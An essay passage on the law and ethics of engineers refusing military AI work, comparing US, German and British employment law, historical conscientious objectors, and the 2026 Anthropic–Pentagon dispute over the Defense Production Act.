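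Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, made the fair objection that the state now had to pay people solely because of their religious beliefs, while a worker who left for an equally pressing secular reason got nothing. The majority wrote that the Constitution's guarantee of religious freedom covers only beliefs "rooted in religion", so an engineer whose objection to weapons is purely moral cannot count on the same result as Thomas, even if Title VII protects her.

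The ruling got Thomas unemployment benefits but not his job. He had sued the state, and nothing in the case required Blaw-Knox to keep him. If he had sued the company under Title VII, it could have argued that it had no work he was willing to do.

### German researchers and a drug for soldiers

Once someone has worked for six months at a German firm with more than ten employees, the firm needs a legally accepted reason to dismiss her. It may dismiss her for her conduct, which usually means that she has broken the contract, or for a reason "in her person", which means that she cannot do the job through no fault of her own. Courts traditionally apply the second ground to long illness, and they also apply it to workers whose conscience prevents them from doing the job.

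The leading case on weapons and conscience concerned research doctors whom a pharmaceutical company dismissed after they refused to help develop a drug against nausea and vomiting. The drug could have helped cancer patients, but the company had also considered its use for soldiers with radiation sickness in a nuclear war. The doctors feared that a drug that kept irradiated soldiers fighting would make such a war easier to contemplate.

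On 24 May 1989 the Federal Labour Court, Germany's highest court for employment disputes, held that an employer may not assign work that puts an employee in an avoidable conflict of conscience. An employment contract usually describes the work only in general terms, and the employer must be fair when it fills in the details. It must therefore weigh the employee's constitutional freedom of conscience against its own constitutional freedom to run a business. According to the Munich Labour Court, which relied on the 1989 ruling, this means considering how serious the intrusion on the employee's conscience is and how likely it is to happen again. It also matters that both sides accepted some limits on their freedom by signing the contract.

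That ruling did not give the doctors their jobs back. A company that cannot fairly assign the disputed work may still dismiss an employee if it has no other work for her, so the case went back to a lower court to determine whether the company had other work for the doctors.

The same court explained the employer's duty in more detail in a case about a Muslim shop assistant, Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Kündigung wegen Glaubenskonflikts* (2011). He had stocked shelves in the drinks department, moved to fresh food at his own request, and in 2008 refused to go back to drinks because he believed that Islam forbade him to help sell alcohol. The store dismissed him. The judges held that the order did not bind him, so he had broken no duty by refusing. Whether the store could still dismiss him for a reason in his person depended on several points:

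- The employer has to show that it had no suitable work elsewhere in the business, even on a changed contract.
- The employee has to say which tasks he cannot do and outline what he could do instead. The shop assistant had suggested bread, fruit and vegetables, or collecting trolleys.
- If a suitable post is vacant and the employer needs someone in it, it should normally offer him the post. It may not have to make colleagues swap jobs with him.
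- If both sides could have foreseen the conflict, the employer need only try the obvious and easy solutions.
- Someone who already knew when he signed that his beliefs would forbid the work generally cannot rely on them later.

Under the last two points, engineers at the same company would have claims of different strength. Someone who joined Google while it still had its weapons pledge had no reason to expect military work. A recruit who joined after the classified contract became public would have a weaker claim to a difficult transfer, but she would lose all protection only if she had known from the start that she could not do the job.

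### The Munich tram

The tram driver whose conflict of conscience ArbG München accepted in May 2026 seemed to have a strong case under these rules. He and two colleagues had written to the management in January 2025, four months before he was assigned to the tram in army camouflage. The company told them every driver had to take whichever tram came up. When his turn came on 30 May, he took over the tram, radioed the controller and got a replacement at the end of the line. The company put a written reprimand in his file, and he sued to have it removed. The company asked the court to declare that he had to drive the tram. The parties settled the dispute over the reprimand, and the court ruled for the company on the rest.

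The judges reasoned that carrying a weapon, and perhaps shooting people, is central to what a pacifist refuses, and that driving a tram with a recruitment slogan on it is peripheral and so weighed much less. The driver had also had to drive it only once in 21 months. They wrote that a regular assignment would have to be judged differently.

The judges acknowledged that the company could easily have kept one driver off one tram. But it would then have to do the same for any of its roughly 5,000 employees, including drivers who might refuse vehicles because of other advertisements and mechanics who might refuse to repair them. The court therefore weighed a small, very rare burden on the driver against a daily scheduling task for the company, and decided that his conscience did not outweigh it.

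Two parts of the Munich court's reasoning look vulnerable. First, it weighed the possible claims of the whole workforce, although it had just required each objector to prove a real conflict, which would keep the number down. The company employs about 650 tram drivers, and only three had objected in the year and three quarters since the tram appeared. The Californian judge in McGinnis's case dismissed the same kind of prediction as speculation. Second, the Munich court said that judges do not review how weighty a matter of conscience is, but then gave the driver's objection little weight because an advertisement is so far removed from using a weapon. The drug in the 1989 case was also far removed from using a weapon, though working on it was an ordinary part of the doctors' jobs.

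The company does have a serious argument, because public transport relies on any driver being able to take any vehicle, and trams and buses carry advertisements for beer, meat and political causes. The driver has appealed the ruling to Munich's higher labour court.

### Britain

The Equality Act 2010 protects philosophical belief. Unlike disabled employees, however, people with a protected belief have no direct right to accommodation under the Act. An employer may not dismiss an engineer for believing that autonomous weapons are wrong. If it dismisses her for refusing to build them, she will usually have to argue indirect discrimination, which is when a rule that applies to everyone, such as "engineers work on the projects we assign", puts people who share her belief at a particular disadvantage. The employer can then defend the rule as "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim".

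A tribunal considering that defence will ask what the company needs and whether it could meet that need in a less harmful way. In *Mba v Merton* (2013), a Christian care worker at a children's home refused to work on Sundays. The Court of Appeal accepted that the rota put her at a disadvantage but held that the council had no practical alternative, because the children needed care every day.

An employer can sometimes justify refusing to accommodate a worker even when an alternative is easy. Lillian Ladele, a registrar for a London council, would not conduct civil partnerships for same-sex couples because of her Christian beliefs. Colleagues could have covered for her, but in 2009 the Court of Appeal held that the council could require her to conduct them because it wanted all its staff to treat the public equally. An AI company might similarly argue that it wants all its staff to support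 national defence. That would probably be less persuasive, because Ladele was refusing a public service to a group that the law protects from discrimination, and the law gives an army no such protection.

The European Court of Human Rights also upheld the council's decision when Ladele took her case there. But in the same judgment, *Eweida and Others v United Kingdom* (2013), the court dropped its old view that a worker who is free to resign has suffered no interference with her beliefs. Judges must now treat the possibility of changing jobs as one factor among several. An employer can still point out that an engineer could work elsewhere, but in Britain this no longer decides the case by itself.

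British employees can also claim unfair dismissal after two years' service, a threshold that falls to six months in January 2027. Refusing a reasonable instruction is normally misconduct, but the tribunal would still ask whether the employer acted reasonably. A company that never considered giving the employee other work would struggle to show that it had.

### One engineer in three countries

Suppose an engineer at an AI company with several thousand employees will write software for supply lines but believes that no machine should decide to kill. Her contract covers any software project, and a court accepts that the law protects her belief. Her manager tells her to spend part of every week on a program that picks targets without human approval.

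In the United States, the company has to look for a way to excuse her. Because it has so many projects, it would struggle to show that this would impose substantial costs, so it would probably reassign her to work of similar standing, though not necessarily on the team she wants. The assumption about her belief matters most in the United States, because the company could dismiss her immediately if the court followed the Third Circuit's stricter definition of religion.

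A German court would almost certainly find that the order did not bind her, because the work is much closer to killing than an advertisement is and would recur every week. She could refuse without breaking her contract, and the company would have to offer her any suitable vacancy before dismissing her. In Britain the company would need to justify its rule, which would be harder given its size, because a colleague could probably take over the work. Reassignment is again the most likely outcome, but a British tribunal can usually only recommend changes and award compensation for discrimination, so she might receive money instead of getting her old job back.

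If the manager instead asked her just once to spend an afternoon correcting the installation guide for the same program, the German position would change most. Under the Munich ruling, a single minor task is a slight intrusion, and the company could point to thousands of other employees who might also claim exemptions. She would probably have to do the work. If she refused, she could receive a formal warning, and she could eventually lose her job for repeated refusals. She could reply, with good reason, that the guide is for a weapon and the tram was not part of one. But the judges stressed how rarely the driver had to act, and that would still count against her.

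American law tends the other way. Title VII does not require a conflict to be frequent or close to the killing, and the Supreme Court would not second-guess Thomas about where his objection began. The rarity of the task, which hurt the driver's case in Munich, would help it in California, because a rare task usually costs the company little to reassign and hardship is then harder to prove.

Britain lies somewhere between them. A tribunal might decide that one afternoon's editing put her at no particular disadvantage. If it decided otherwise, the company would need a reason for not asking someone else to do it, and wanting staff to follow orders might not be enough.

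| | Targeting software every week | One minor task | No other work exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Reassignment, if the law covers her belief | Probably excused | Lawful dismissal; benefit if her objection is religious |
| Germany | Order not binding; reassignment to a suitable vacancy | Probably has to do it, pending the Munich appeal | Lawful dismissal with notice |
| Britain | Reassignment or compensation, unless the employer can justify its rule | Uncertain | Probably lawful dismissal |

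Someone who resigns because of the work may also have trouble getting unemployment benefit outside the United States. Britain and Germany normally withhold it for a time from people who leave a job voluntarily without a good enough reason. A serious conflict of conscience can be a good enough reason, but the worker would have to persuade the benefit office.

These laws apply only when a particular duty conflicts with an employee's conscience, as when Thomas had to work on turrets and McGinnis had to handle forms at her counter. They would have done little for Alex Turner or Sofia Liguori, who objected to their employer's contracts.

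## Can work on a general-purpose AI model be kept apart from its military use?

An employer can excuse an engineer from weapons work only if the two can agree on which work that is. The Supreme Court did not ask whether Eddie Thomas's line between sheet steel and tank turrets was sensible, but a company that has to find an objector another job needs a line a manager can apply. Such a line is hard to draw for a general-purpose model because civilian and military customers use the same product.

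### Helping with something you think is wrong

For centuries, Catholic theologians have classified the ways one person can help another do wrong. In formal cooperation the helper shares the wrongdoer's aim, like a getaway driver who wants the bank robbed. In material cooperation he contributes without sharing the aim, like the mechanic who serviced the car. Material cooperation is direct if the helper takes part in the act itself, and remote if other people's decisions stand between his work and the harm. On this view, a good enough reason, such as needing to keep a job, can justify remote help but hardly ever direct help.

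A related doctrine, double effect, separates what a person intends from what she only foresees. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether her work would have failed if the bad result had never happened. An engineer who trains a model to pick out tanks for a missile has failed if no missile can use it, whereas an engineer who makes a model better at algebra has still succeeded if no army ever buys it.

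Bruno Tesch's firm in Hamburg sold Zyklon B, a pesticide that many customers used against lice. In 1946 a British military court sentenced Tesch and his deputy to death for supplying it to concentration camps, because they knew that the SS was killing people with it. The court acquitted a technician at the firm who could neither influence the sales nor stop them. No AI contract is comparable to that crime, but the judgment is relevant to any product with an innocent use. Sellers who know that a particular buyer is using their product to do harm can't excuse the sale by pointing to their other customers, and the people who decide on sales carry more of the blame than the people who work on the product.

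### Ditches and milk

Men in Civilian Public Service also had to decide which work was too closely tied to the military. The Mennonite-run camp at Colorado Springs opened in June 1941, and Civilian Public Service's *CPS Camp Number 005* describes its work as irrigation projects for soil conservation. One day an Amish crew leader drove his men back to camp at midday because he and others had realised that they were helping to prepare the ground for an army base, which became Fort Carson. Richard Hunter, the Methodist who had doubted whether his Mennonite campmates held convictions of their own, recalled that the incident changed his mind. He wrote that "there was not a lot of talk and debate" in a recollection that Peace Theology reprints.

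Moving earth for a base is much like moving earth for a ditch, so the crew leader was objecting to the purpose of the work rather than the task itself. He could object because the purpose had become obvious at the site, and because the Mennonite Central Committee had reserved the right to refuse work that contributed to war.

Farm work caused a longer argument. Selective Service let farmers within 25 miles of a camp use CPS men as emergency labour, which local publicity often called "war work". The Civilian Public Service Story calls this emergency labour the most controversial part of the farm programme, and reports that most of the men took part reluctantly and some refused. Food is a general-purpose product, and nobody could tell which of it would go to soldiers and which to civilians.

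The churches eventually took a stand over the men's farm wages. In September 1942 the Comptroller General, who supervised federal spending, ruled that the wages had to go to the Treasury for the war effort. According to Civilian Public Service's *CPS Camp Number 097*, the board that represented the churches in Washington then refused to send any more men to six newly approved counties in Wisconsin. In March 1943 Selective Service agreed to hold the wages in a "frozen fund" until the war was over, and men began transferring to dairy farms again. The settlement covered the wages but did not change where the milk went. Any such settlement may be able to cover only the part of a contribution that someone can trace and redirect.

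### Operation Whitecoat

Seventh-day Adventists generally accepted noncombatant service. In 1954 the army began asking Adventist draftees it had trained as medics to volunteer for experiments at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the centre of its biological weapons programme. About 2,300 men joined what became Operation Whitecoat before it ended with the draft in 1973. Researchers exposed volunteers to diseases such as Q fever and tularaemia, then treated them. They also tested the safety of vaccines against diseases such as plague and yellow fever. The Military Health System's *Human Subject Research at Fort Detrick* (2015) counts about 150 studies and reports no deaths or lasting injuries.

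The church's leaders called this "humanitarian service of the highest type", reasoning that publishing a treatment for a disease would make the disease useless as a weapon. But Martin Turner (1970) argued in *Project Whitecoat*, an article in an Adventist journal, that a vaccine makes the weapon usable, because an army has to protect its own troops before it spreads a disease. He quoted an army manual that called chemical and biological defence "a prerequisite to attack capability".

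He also interviewed the project's commander, Colonel Dan Crozier, in November 1969. Crozier said that his medical unit and the offensive laboratory were separate organisations. But he confirmed that his unit supplied the laboratory with vaccines developed through experiments on the volunteers, and that the weapons researchers could not do without these vaccines. He saw no ethical problem, because "we can't help what use others may make of our work". Two months earlier, a church committee had visited the base and interviewed Crozier and his staff. One of its members then assured Adventist colleges that the project had no relationship to biological warfare, "directly or indirectly". That was wrong, and the committee had considered only information from the army.

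Crozier's position has some merit. The same vaccines protected laboratory workers and could have protected civilians, and the volunteers had agreed to medical research on themselves, which harmed nobody else. Religion News Service's *Adventist Whitecoats* (2003) reports that many veterans at a reunion said they would do it again. But they had a right to know where the vaccines went before they volunteered. An organisation chart and a guarded fence separated the medical and offensive programmes, but the vaccines passed freely between them. President Nixon did more to separate them when he renounced biological weapons that same month, because the offensive programme then closed while the medical work continued.

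### Lewis Fry Richardson's two resignations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, was working for Britain's Meteorological Office when the First World War began. The office wanted to find enemy guns by the tremors they caused. Richardson avoided the work without openly refusing it, and his director noted that he had a conscientious objection to helping locate "engines of destruction". Richardson asked for leave to join a Quaker ambulance unit, did not get it, and resigned in 1917 to join anyway.

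The office took Richardson back after the war, but he resigned again in 1920 when the Air Ministry took it over. Watson (2026), in *Lewis Fry Richardson*, writes that the takeover distressed him because he saw his research as having nothing to do with war. But commanders could also use weather forecasts, and MacTutor's *Richardson, Lewis Fry* explains that he felt unable to work directly for the armed services. He looked unsuccessfully for a university post where he could continue his research. He taught physics and mathematics at a teacher training college and later ran a technical college in Paisley.

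Richardson kept publishing. His 1922 book on calculating the weather from equations anticipated how forecasters work today, and any air force could read it. At that stage he cared whom he worked for but let anyone use his results. Later he became stricter. Graham Sutton, a scientist at Porton Down, the British centre for chemical warfare research, asked him to help with research on how substances spread through the upper air. Sutton told him that no scientist could protect original work from uses he would condemn. According to Richardson's wife, Richardson destroyed some unpublished research once he realised that it might help to spread poison gas. Yet that kind of knowledge also helps people survive a gas attack. As an air-raid warden in the Second World War, Richardson was annoyed that the official gas training ignored his findings on wind and turbulence.

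An AI engineer whose company signs a defence contract is in much the same position as Richardson in 1920. She does the same work as before, but now has a connection to the armed forces. Richardson's rule was easy to apply because anybody could see who ran the office, but no transfer within the office would have satisfied it, so he had to give up the career he wanted.

### How a model reaches a customer

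Making a general-purpose model and delivering it to a customer takes five main steps, and a military task becomes easier to identify with each step.

1. In pretraining, engineers run vast amounts of text, code and images through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, until it predicts well what comes next. This takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. The result serves every later customer, so there is usually no military part to refuse.
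2. In later training, engineers reward the model for solving problems, using software tools and following instructions, and teach it which requests to refuse. Nearly all of this is for everyone as well. A set of exercises on reading radar images for an air force would be an exception, and a manager could give it to someone else.
3. In adaptation, engineers fit the model to one customer. They may train it further on the customer's documents, connect it to the customer's databases, write its standing instructions or change its safety filters, as Google has agreed to do at the US government's request. The customer's name is on the work.
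4. In hosting, engineers install the weights on machines and keep them running. A classified network needs its own installation, cut off from the internet, and staff with security clearance.
5. In support, engineers repair faults, teach people to use the system and install new versions.

A company can therefore keep an objector out of the last three steps without much trouble, and cleared staff already work in separate teams. But when the company improves the model, it will normally send the new version to the classified network too. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex* (2026) reported that ChatGPT was already available to the military for nonsensitive work when OpenAI began discussing classified use. An engineer who was improving ChatGPT for students was therefore also improving it for the Pentagon.

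The company could keep general work out of military use by freezing the military version, so that nothing the general team did after an agreed date would reach the armed forces. But models improve so quickly that a frozen one would soon lag behind competitors' models, and few defence ministries would accept that. Training an entirely separate military model would also work, but the company would have to pay for training, the most expensive step, twice.

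### Six jobs

The test of whether the work would have failed if no armed force had used it separates six typical jobs fairly well.

| Job | Who uses the result? | A failure if no armed force used it? | Can a manager take her off it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting a model to pick targets from drone video | The armed forces | Yes | Yes |
| Loosening the safety filters for a defence ministry | The armed forces | Yes | Yes |
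| Installing the model on a classified network | The armed forces and perhaps spies | Yes | Yes |
| Fitting the model to a military hospital's records | Military doctors | Yes | Yes |
| Making the model invent fewer false answers | Every customer | No | Only by moving her off the shared model |
| Improving its general reasoning | Every customer | No | Only by moving her off the shared model |

Adapting a model for targeting is direct cooperation, and nearly everyone who objects to any military work would refuse to do it. Someone who objects only to autonomous weapons might agree if a person approved each target. Adapting a model for a military hospital is closest to noncombatant service. Objectors in the 1940s disagreed about whether to accept such service, so engineers will probably disagree about the hospital work too, and a company should let each of them decide.

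Changing filters and installing software are harder to judge, because the engineer may never learn what the customer does with them. She is closer to the use than someone who works on algebra, and she has given the customer something it could not otherwise have had. A pacifist has good reason to refuse both tasks. An objector to autonomous weapons needs to know which requests the new filters would let through. If the company can't tell her, it should assume that her objection applies, since she is asking only to swap one installation for another.

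Nobody can split the work of improving a model's training or reducing its false answers into civilian and military parts. Suppose that an engineer's new training method raises the share of difficult problems that a model solves from 70% to 75%. The gain helps a chemist, a tax adviser and an officer planning an air strike, and the engineer cannot limit it to the first two. Reducing false answers could save civilians from a strike on the wrong house, but it could also persuade a commander to rely on the model more often.

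*The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026) argues that AI researchers are connected to weapons even when they don't work on any. It borrows the idea of an "implicated subject", a person who benefits from a harmful system and helps to sustain it without controlling it. Military agencies fund basic research partly to build relationships with universities and train a future workforce, so the paper argues that calling a project "basic" doesn't free it from military ties. It advises researchers to avoid military money where they can. The connection probably exists, but it is a poor guide to who should be excused from what, because it covers nearly everyone in the field and the paper says that implication is not guilt. The paper's main remedy is collective political action, which transferring an engineer to other work would not replace.

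An engineer who objects to helping the military even indirectly could move to a model with a narrower purpose. DeepMind builds some for weather forecasting, and she might be content working on those, although Richardson's experience suggests that not every objector would be.

### What researchers and the public have said

Surveys of AI researchers, now several years old, mostly support drawing a line between uses. In a 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, while 20% strongly opposed work on surveillance and only 6% work on logistics. Respondents were judging colleagues, which is easier than deciding whether to turn down a project oneself.

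*“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports a survey that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology emailed to about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies between March and May 2020. Of the 160 who replied, 38% felt positive about working on a project funded by the Department of Defense, nearly 40% were neutral and fewer than a quarter were negative.

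The survey included an experiment in which each imaginary project had one of three purposes: disaster or other humanitarian relief, the department's office work, or improving performance on the battlefield. People were more willing to work on the humanitarian projects than on either of the others. Distance from the fighting was evidently not enough to attract them, since office work is also far from it. They wanted the work to do some good, as Don DeVault had when he asked to work on penicillin but was assigned to duck ponds.

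The response rate was 4%, so we can't use these percentages to estimate how common objectors are. Aiken and colleagues found that the people who replied resembled the wider workforce in location, type of work and size of employer, but couldn't check whether the two groups held similar opinions. The comparison between purposes is more reliable, because the same kind of people judged each purpose.

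*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer survey on related questions, completed in mid-2024 by 4,260 AI researchers, most of them at universities. Two thirds agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the effects of those systems. An engineer who believes this will not be reassured to hear that her contribution to military use was remote. The researchers were also much less supportive of public funding for military AI than for health or education.

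In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 members of the public in nine countries, including the United States, China, Germany and Britain, about six military uses of AI (*Beyond Killer Robots*, 2026). Three uses were lethal and three were not. Each group had one use in which the machine advised a person, one in which it acted under a person's control and one in which it acted alone. Support was lower for the lethal uses and fell as the machine acted more independently. Machines that kill on their own had the least support in every country. People who rejected such machines on principle did not generally oppose the other military uses.

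An engineer who refuses to work on autonomous weapons but accepts other military work holds a view that much of the public would recognise. Since the contracts of 2026, nobody seems to have asked engineers the harder question of whether they would object to improving a model that they know the armed forces will use.

### If somebody else does it instead

The army built Fort Carson without the Amish crew. An AI company can likewise assign a colleague to a targeting project when an engineer objects to working on it, much as Mennonites once paid other men to serve in their place. Even the CPS men on mental hospital wards helped the country manage by filling in for attendants who had left for war jobs.

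The English philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist with a family to support, can't find work. A friend offers him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, and tells him that if he refuses, it will go to a man who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. If only results matter, George should take the job and do it slowly. Williams thought this reasoning ignored the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves. George's opposition to these weapons is part of who he is, and anyone who expects him to set it aside whenever someone worse is available misunderstands what a conviction is.

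Williams seems right about George, and the same reasoning applies to an engineer whose colleague will take over her task if she refuses. States that exempt pacifists must believe something similar, since they know that another man will serve in the pacifist's place.

The effect of her refusal also depends on how rare her skills are. Suppose a targeting project needs ten engineers. If 400 people at the company could do the work and 40 refuse, the project goes ahead as planned. If only twelve could do it and four refuse, the company is two people short. Refusals hinder the project only in the second case, which is also when the employer has the strongest reason to deny an accommodation.

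The answer about one's own acts has a drawback for engineers who rely on it. If an engineer objects to taking part herself, general reasoning is the least troubling of the six jobs, and a transfer to it gives her what she needs. But it may be the worst of the six if she cares about how much the armed forces gain, because better reasoning strengthens every military use at once, and the people who can improve it are harder to replace than those who install software. She would help the armed forces more by accepting the transfer than by staying where she was.

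## If the government compelled the work

The engineers who refused military work between 2018 and 2026 could all resign, unlike the men in Civilian Public Service (CPS). CPS would be a much closer precedent if a government forced engineers to build military AI, either by drafting them or by ordering their company to do the work. The United States has a law for each method, and in February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the second law against Anthropic.

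### What the draft law provides

Congress let the power to conscript men lapse in 1973 but kept the rest of the statute, so a president who wanted a draft would need Congress to restore that power. Section 6(j) of the Military Selective Service Act still exempts people who oppose all war, and a man who also refused noncombatant service would do 24 months of civilian work. The Selective Service System says on its website that in a national emergency it would provide personnel for the military and alternative service for objectors. Since *Gillette*, engineers who object only to one war or one weapon cannot use the exemption.

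Engineers with no religion have an insecure claim to exemption. The section still excludes "a merely personal moral code", and they qualify only because four justices read those words narrowly in Elliott Welsh's case. A Supreme Court that preferred the plain wording could reject that reading. The Court has never held that the Constitution requires an exemption for objectors.

In December 2025 Congress made draft registration automatic. From 19 December 2026, Selective Service is supposed to find men under 26 in other agencies' records and register them itself. Hasbrouck's *Selective Service Withdraws Proposed Rules for ‘Automatic’ Draft Registration* (2026) reports that the agency sent its proposed rules to the White House in March and withdrew them on 23 July. The agency would have to start the review again, publish the rules for comment and put its new forms through two rounds of comment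 lasting 90 days in total. COMD's *Automatic Registration for a Military Draft* (2026), a flyer from a group that opposes the draft, says the agency had published no details by 27 November. With two weeks to go, automatic registration looks unlikely to start on time unless the agency skips some of these steps.

Hasbrouck, who went to prison in the 1980s for organising resistance to registration, thinks the White House is avoiding talk of a draft during an unpopular war with Iran. That is plausible, but neither the White House nor the agency has explained the withdrawal. FCNL, the Quakers' lobby in Washington, wants Congress to abolish registration instead of automating it (*Automatic Draft Registration*, 2026). Until now absolutists could refuse to register, and millions of other men have simply not bothered. If the government can register a man without his help, his first chance to refuse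 will come when it calls him up. COMD advises young men to start writing down now why they would oppose a war, which is the kind of evidence a draft board would want.

An ordinary draft would miss most AI engineers, because it would cover only men and start with those turning 20. To get experienced engineers, the government would have to draft people for their skills.

### Drafting people for their skills

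The United States already has a plan of this kind for health workers, Selective Service's Health Care Personnel Delivery System, which Congress asked for in 1987. If Congress activated it in an emergency, men and women between 20 and 45 in more than 60 health occupations would have to register. The military would draft a small share of them, deferring people whose communities could not manage without them. Draftees would need little training, because they would already know their jobs.

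Under a similar plan for AI, the government would have trouble deciding whom to register. Doctors and nurses hold licences, so a state knows who they are. But nobody licenses AI engineers, so the government would probably have to ask companies for lists of their staff.

The health plan is also easier for most people to accept in good conscience than an AI plan would be. From 1950 the United States drafted doctors under a special law, and in *Orloff v. Willoughby* (1953) the Supreme Court agreed that the army must assign a man drafted for his profession to work within it, though the Court would not supervise his particular duties. This protects a doctor who dislikes war, because he will be treating patients. But an engineer drafted for her knowledge of AI would have a right to do AI work, which may be what she objects to.

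The army has used technical conscripts to build a weapon before. During the Manhattan Project it sent soldiers with scientific or engineering training to the laboratories, and by 1945 about 1,800 of them were at Los Alamos. Joseph Rotblat, a civilian there, could ask to leave when he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project, but a soldier who also wanted to leave did not have that option.

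Officials have considered extending the idea to computing several times. In 2003 the acting director of Selective Service proposed that the agency register women as well as men, raise the age limit to 34 and record skills such as computing and foreign languages. The Pentagon did not take it up. In 2016 Congress set up a commission on national service and asked it to consider drafting people with skills in fields such as cybersecurity, whatever their age or sex. In its final report in 2020, the commission preferred to recruit volunteers.

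According to Hasbrouck, the agency's planning exercise in January 2026 gave priority to a "special-skills" draft of men and women up to age 45. Such a draft might cover occupations such as cybersecurity specialists, robotics operators, computer network technicians, welders and divers. AI researchers are not on the list, though adding them would be easy. The agency would still need a new law before it could draft any of these people.

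The government would have a strong case in a war for survival, because it would be hard to justify sending 20-year-olds to the front while exempting a well-paid engineer who could do more for the country's defence than any of them. But compulsion is less effective when supervisors can't easily see whether someone is trying. The supervisors at Germfask could hardly get college graduates to dig duck ponds. An unwilling researcher could fail on purpose for months without anyone being able to prove it. The army has so far looked for volunteers, and in 2025 it commissioned four technology executives as reserve officers.

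### Is it involuntary servitude?

The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, also bans involuntary servitude. Men who had refused to register in 1917 argued that this made the draft unconstitutional. In the *Selective Draft Law Cases* (1918), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument. It called military service a citizen's "supreme and noble duty" and said the objection was "refuted by its mere statement". The Court gave little reasoning on this point, but American courts have followed the ruling ever since.

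The ruling covers soldiers, but lower courts extended the power to draft to CPS's civilian work. It's less clear that Congress could draft an engineer directly into a job at a private company. President Roosevelt asked Congress in 1944 for a law to conscript civilian workers. The House passed a version in 1945, but the Senate rejected it. The Supreme Court has also protected the right to quit an ordinary job. In *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), it struck down a Florida law that let the state jail workers who took an advance on their wages and then left. The Court reasoned that a worker's main defence against bad treatment is being able to change employers.

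A government that wanted to force an engineer to work would therefore be safest drafting her into the military. She would then have the same choice as any other conscript.

### What the Defense Production Act can require

The government could also give orders to the engineers' employer rather than the engineers themselves. The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes the act's main powers. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but his analysis treats the government's position fairly.

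- The president can move the government's orders to the front of the queue. Agencies do this routinely, including for software.
- The president can make a company accept a contract that it is capable of performing.
- The president can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions seem necessary. The government used this power to ration metals in the Korean War but has seldom used it since.

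How far the last two go depends on whether the government wants an existing product or a new one. Suppose the Pentagon demands the same Claude model without the contract terms that restrict its use. It can argue that only the terms of sale would change. Anthropic can reply that this would be a new product because it doesn't sell unrestricted access to anyone, and that the regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation slightly favours the government.

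The Pentagon's case would be weaker if it demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safety restrictions, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The demand would also resemble the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge refused one of those requests because Congress had not granted that power. The government would have a stronger legal basis than the FBI did, since this Act does allow compulsion. A company might also argue that the order forced it to express values it rejects, a question no court has settled.

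None of this requires an engineer to stay in her job. The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* excludes "contracts of employment" from the power to give government contracts priority, and Congress included this exclusion in the original Act of 1950. The allocation power covers "services" and does not repeat the exclusion, so a government lawyer might try to argue that it covers labour. But it would be very strange for Congress to protect employment contracts in one clause and allow the conscription of workers in the next, and the Thirteenth Amendment would be a further obstacle.

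An order would still weaken the engineer's position at work. It would name a product and a deadline and let the company choose who did the work, so a large company could assign someone else. But a company that wilfully disobeys an order commits a crime, so it could much more easily show that excusing her from the work would cause undue hardship. A manager who would happily have moved her in peacetime might then have to dismiss her if she refused.

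Resignation would be a check on the government if few people could do the work. An order to retrain a model would depend on a small number of researchers, and if enough of them left, the company could no longer comply. Drafted men had no such power over the state. Congress would also have to renew the Act, since the extension in force in February 2026 ran only to September.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

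Anthropic was already a military supplier when the dispute began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, given how grave a mistake could be, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws did not foresee.

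An engineer with the same two limits would be a use-specific objector. Amodei's reliability argument would not help her much under the British test of belief, because it concerns today's technology. But he also appealed to conscience, writing two days after meeting Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in February 2026 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

At that meeting, on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats contradict each other, since one implies that the company is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential to it.

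At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the label soon afterwards and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company, but said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reported that the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Defense Production Act.

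If Hegseth had carried out that threat, some of Anthropic's engineers might have had to choose between obeying a government order and leaving. They never faced that choice because he punished the company instead.

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
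| Law behind the label | Defence procurement law that Congress wrote after 2010 warnings about sabotage | Supply chain security law of 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March: suspended the label and both bans | 8 April: refused to suspend the label |
| Main ruling | 27 August: label and bans unlawful | 25 September: label lawful, by two votes to one |

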